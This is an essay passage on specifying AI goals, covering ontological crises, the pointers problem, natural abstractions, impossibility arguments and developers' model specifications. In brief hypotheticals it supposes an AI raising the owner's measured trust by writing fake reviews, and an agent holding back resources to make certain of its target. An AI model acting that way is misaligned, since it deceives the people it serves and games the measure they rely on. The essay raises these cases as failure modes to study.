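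A third remedy, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is to require a safety specification that can be satisfied completely, so that the AI has no reason to do more. If the goal is 60 hours on orders and no more, 40 hours remain for questions and the owner's value is 7.78, close to the best possible, even though the goal doesn't mention questions. This is a strong reason to prefer limits and targets to quantities that an AI should maximise. The protection is incomplete, because an agent trying to make certain of reaching 60 might keep the other 40 hours in reserve.

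### When the AI's concepts change

Adding the missing attribute to the goal works only if the AI has a concept for it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent learns more and replaces the model, those things may not exist in the new one. He called this an *ontological crisis*.

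De Blanc looked for a way to carry the goal across. His method matches states of the new model with states of the old one, with some probability, so that actions lead from state to state in as nearly as possible the same way in both. A new state *s* then inherits the value of the old states *o* that it resembles:

*U*new(*s*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *s*) × *U*old(*o*)

Suppose the shop's agent assigns a value of 1 to each active customer and 0 to each unused account. It later discovers that some accounts belong to automated resellers. A reseller's program orders often, pays on time and responds to discounts, so the method might match it to "active customer" with a probability of 0.9 and assign it a value of 0.9. The owner, who wanted people to enjoy the lamps, might value it at 0. The method matches things by how they behave, and the old model didn't include the owner's reason for caring about customers.

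John Wentworth described a more general difficulty in a 2020 essay on the "pointers problem". He argued that people's values are about things in their own models of the world, including things they can't observe directly. For example, the owner wants customers to trust the shop. Trust isn't recorded in any log, so the owner infers it from reviews, complaints and repeat orders. An AI might predict all of these better than the owner even if nothing in its model corresponds to trust.

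The owner wants customers to actually trust the shop, and would want the AI to use its better knowledge to achieve this. The AI should therefore not maximise the owner's estimate of trust, which it could raise with fake reviews. But to pursue actual trust, the AI needs something in its model that corresponds to the owner's word "trust". Sometimes the model may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person cares about, as when the person wants to keep a ghost happy.

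### Do different minds find the same concepts?

Wentworth's hopeful reply is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind will arrive at largely the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. The pressure in a tyre summarises the movements of a vast number of molecules, and the summary is all that matters for nearly everything outside the tyre. Any system built to predict how a car will drive therefore has a reason to learn the concept of pressure. If trust is a concept of this kind, a capable AI will probably have it, and the remaining task is to find it inside the AI and refer to it. Level 4 on the scale of specifications, which uses neural networks to represent human concepts, depends on something like this hypothesis being true.

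Some evidence supports the hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared how language models represent captions with how vision models represent the matching pictures. The better the language model, the more closely the items it represented as similar matched those in the vision models, though the two kinds of model had learned from different data. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal representation of a document into another's without training on matched examples.

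But the agreement between language and vision was low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger models score higher on some of these measures merely because of their size. After correction for this effect, models still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared.

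These experiments mostly concern what pictures and texts are about. A good model of the world probably has a concept of a tree, but it may not have the owner's concept of what a customer is "owed", since even people who share a language and a culture disagree about that. A model trained on human writing will at least have learned how people use the word, which de Blanc could not assume in 2011. Developers still need to show that an AI applies the human concept when it acts in unfamiliar situations.

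### Two claims of impossibility

Some recent papers claim that no specification can ever capture what people value. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory to argue that no specification of harm can be complete. The central theorem is

*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*)

where *O* is the truth about which situations are harmful, *S* is the specification, *H* measures uncertainty, and *I* measures how much the specification reveals about the truth. Young gives only a sketch of a proof. It starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification and infers that harm must therefore contain information the specification lacks.

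That inference is wrong. A fair coin toss is external to a camera, and its result has one bit of uncertainty. A camera that films every toss correctly captures the whole bit, so the two sides of the formula are equal. Being external is therefore not enough to create a gap, and the proof assumes the gap instead of deriving it.

Young also proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *S*) / *H*(*O*) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning safer. But a specification that labelled every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its labels would recover the correct ones. Young labels three further claims as conjectures, including one that no finite amount of learning can give a system the complete meaning of an ambiguous concept.

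The paper's medical triage example is better than its theorem. A doctor can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and the instruction "minimise harm" doesn't settle which. People disagree about this even when they agree on all the medical facts. This disagreement makes it hard to specify harm completely, but a specification could still cover the many cases people agree on.

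*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a philosophical argument rather than a mathematical one, combining three old problems. The first is Hume's point that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale. The third is that a capable AI changes the world in ways that make its specification outdated. For example, developers might train an AI to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. If the AI later becomes a trusted companion, users may approve things only because of that relationship, and their approval would still meet the old definition of consent.

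Spizzirri argues that the usual solutions undermine each other. Developers can keep several values separate instead of adding them up, but the AI must still choose one action, and the values may have changed meaning in the meantime. In an earlier version of the paper, Spizzirri argued against specifying values in general. The April 2026 version limits the claim to static specifications, which don't change in response to the process they govern. Spizzirri concedes that the argument doesn't prove every static approach must fail, and accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under supervision.

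In that form the conclusion is plausible but modest, since few people want to write down human values once and never revise them. The second problem is also less serious for a safety specification than for a complete ranking of outcomes, because a rule against making a deadly virus doesn't require anyone to weigh liberty against mercy. Spizzirri instead prefers a system whose values develop through continuing contact with people. No such system exists yet, and Spizzirri admits that its values might drift from human ones or that someone might manipulate them.

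Some of the results that Spizzirri summarises do have proofs. Rajeev Alur and colleagues showed in 2021 that no learning method can guarantee good behaviour for rules that must hold forever, because a tiny change in the odds can change which plan is best. Given unlimited time, a plan that fails once in a billion steps is certain to break the rule "never fail", but no finite amount of experience can reliably distinguish it from a plan that never fails. A rule that has to hold for only a year avoids this particular problem.

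### What developers do instead

The companies that build the leading models have mostly described the behaviour they want in ordinary language. An early example was *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which asked for an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these words because they were "simple and memorable", and acknowledged that they were ambiguous and would sometimes conflict. Newer documents are far longer, but they would still be at about level 2 on the scale for guaranteed safe AI, because a model that nobody fully understands has to interpret them.

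The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, reserves rules for situations where the possible consequences are too serious to let a user or developer override them. OpenAI considered rules the wrong tool for many other conflicts, such as how to discuss a controversial topic, so the document sets defaults for those that people can change. It also ranks instructions by their source, so a developer's instruction normally takes priority over a user's. This ranking settles many conflicts without deciding whose values are better.

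Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement than on rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and Anthropic worries about what a model learns from following a bad one. If Claude always recommended professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution therefore explains its reasons at length and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make biological weapons.

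According to the magazine *THE Journal*, Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. The draft had not yet been used in training.

Language models can apply natural-language specifications to cases that their writers never considered, which no formula can do. But two readers may apply the same sentence differently. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness and a company's profits, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

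OpenAI's models disagreed with one another even though they share a specification, while disagreement between companies' models is expected because their documents differ. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the specification frequently. When three strong models judged whether answers complied with it, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers deliberately looked for difficult conflicts, so ordinary requests would cause far less disagreement, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

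Better drafting reduces the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2025, by Luxi He and colleagues, tested two methods borrowed from law. One was to rewrite rules that a panel of models had interpreted differently, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. The other was to give the panel principles for interpreting rules, like those courts use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, each method made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent. Models can still agree on an interpretation that the rule's writers never intended, so someone who knows the rule's purpose also has to review the cases.
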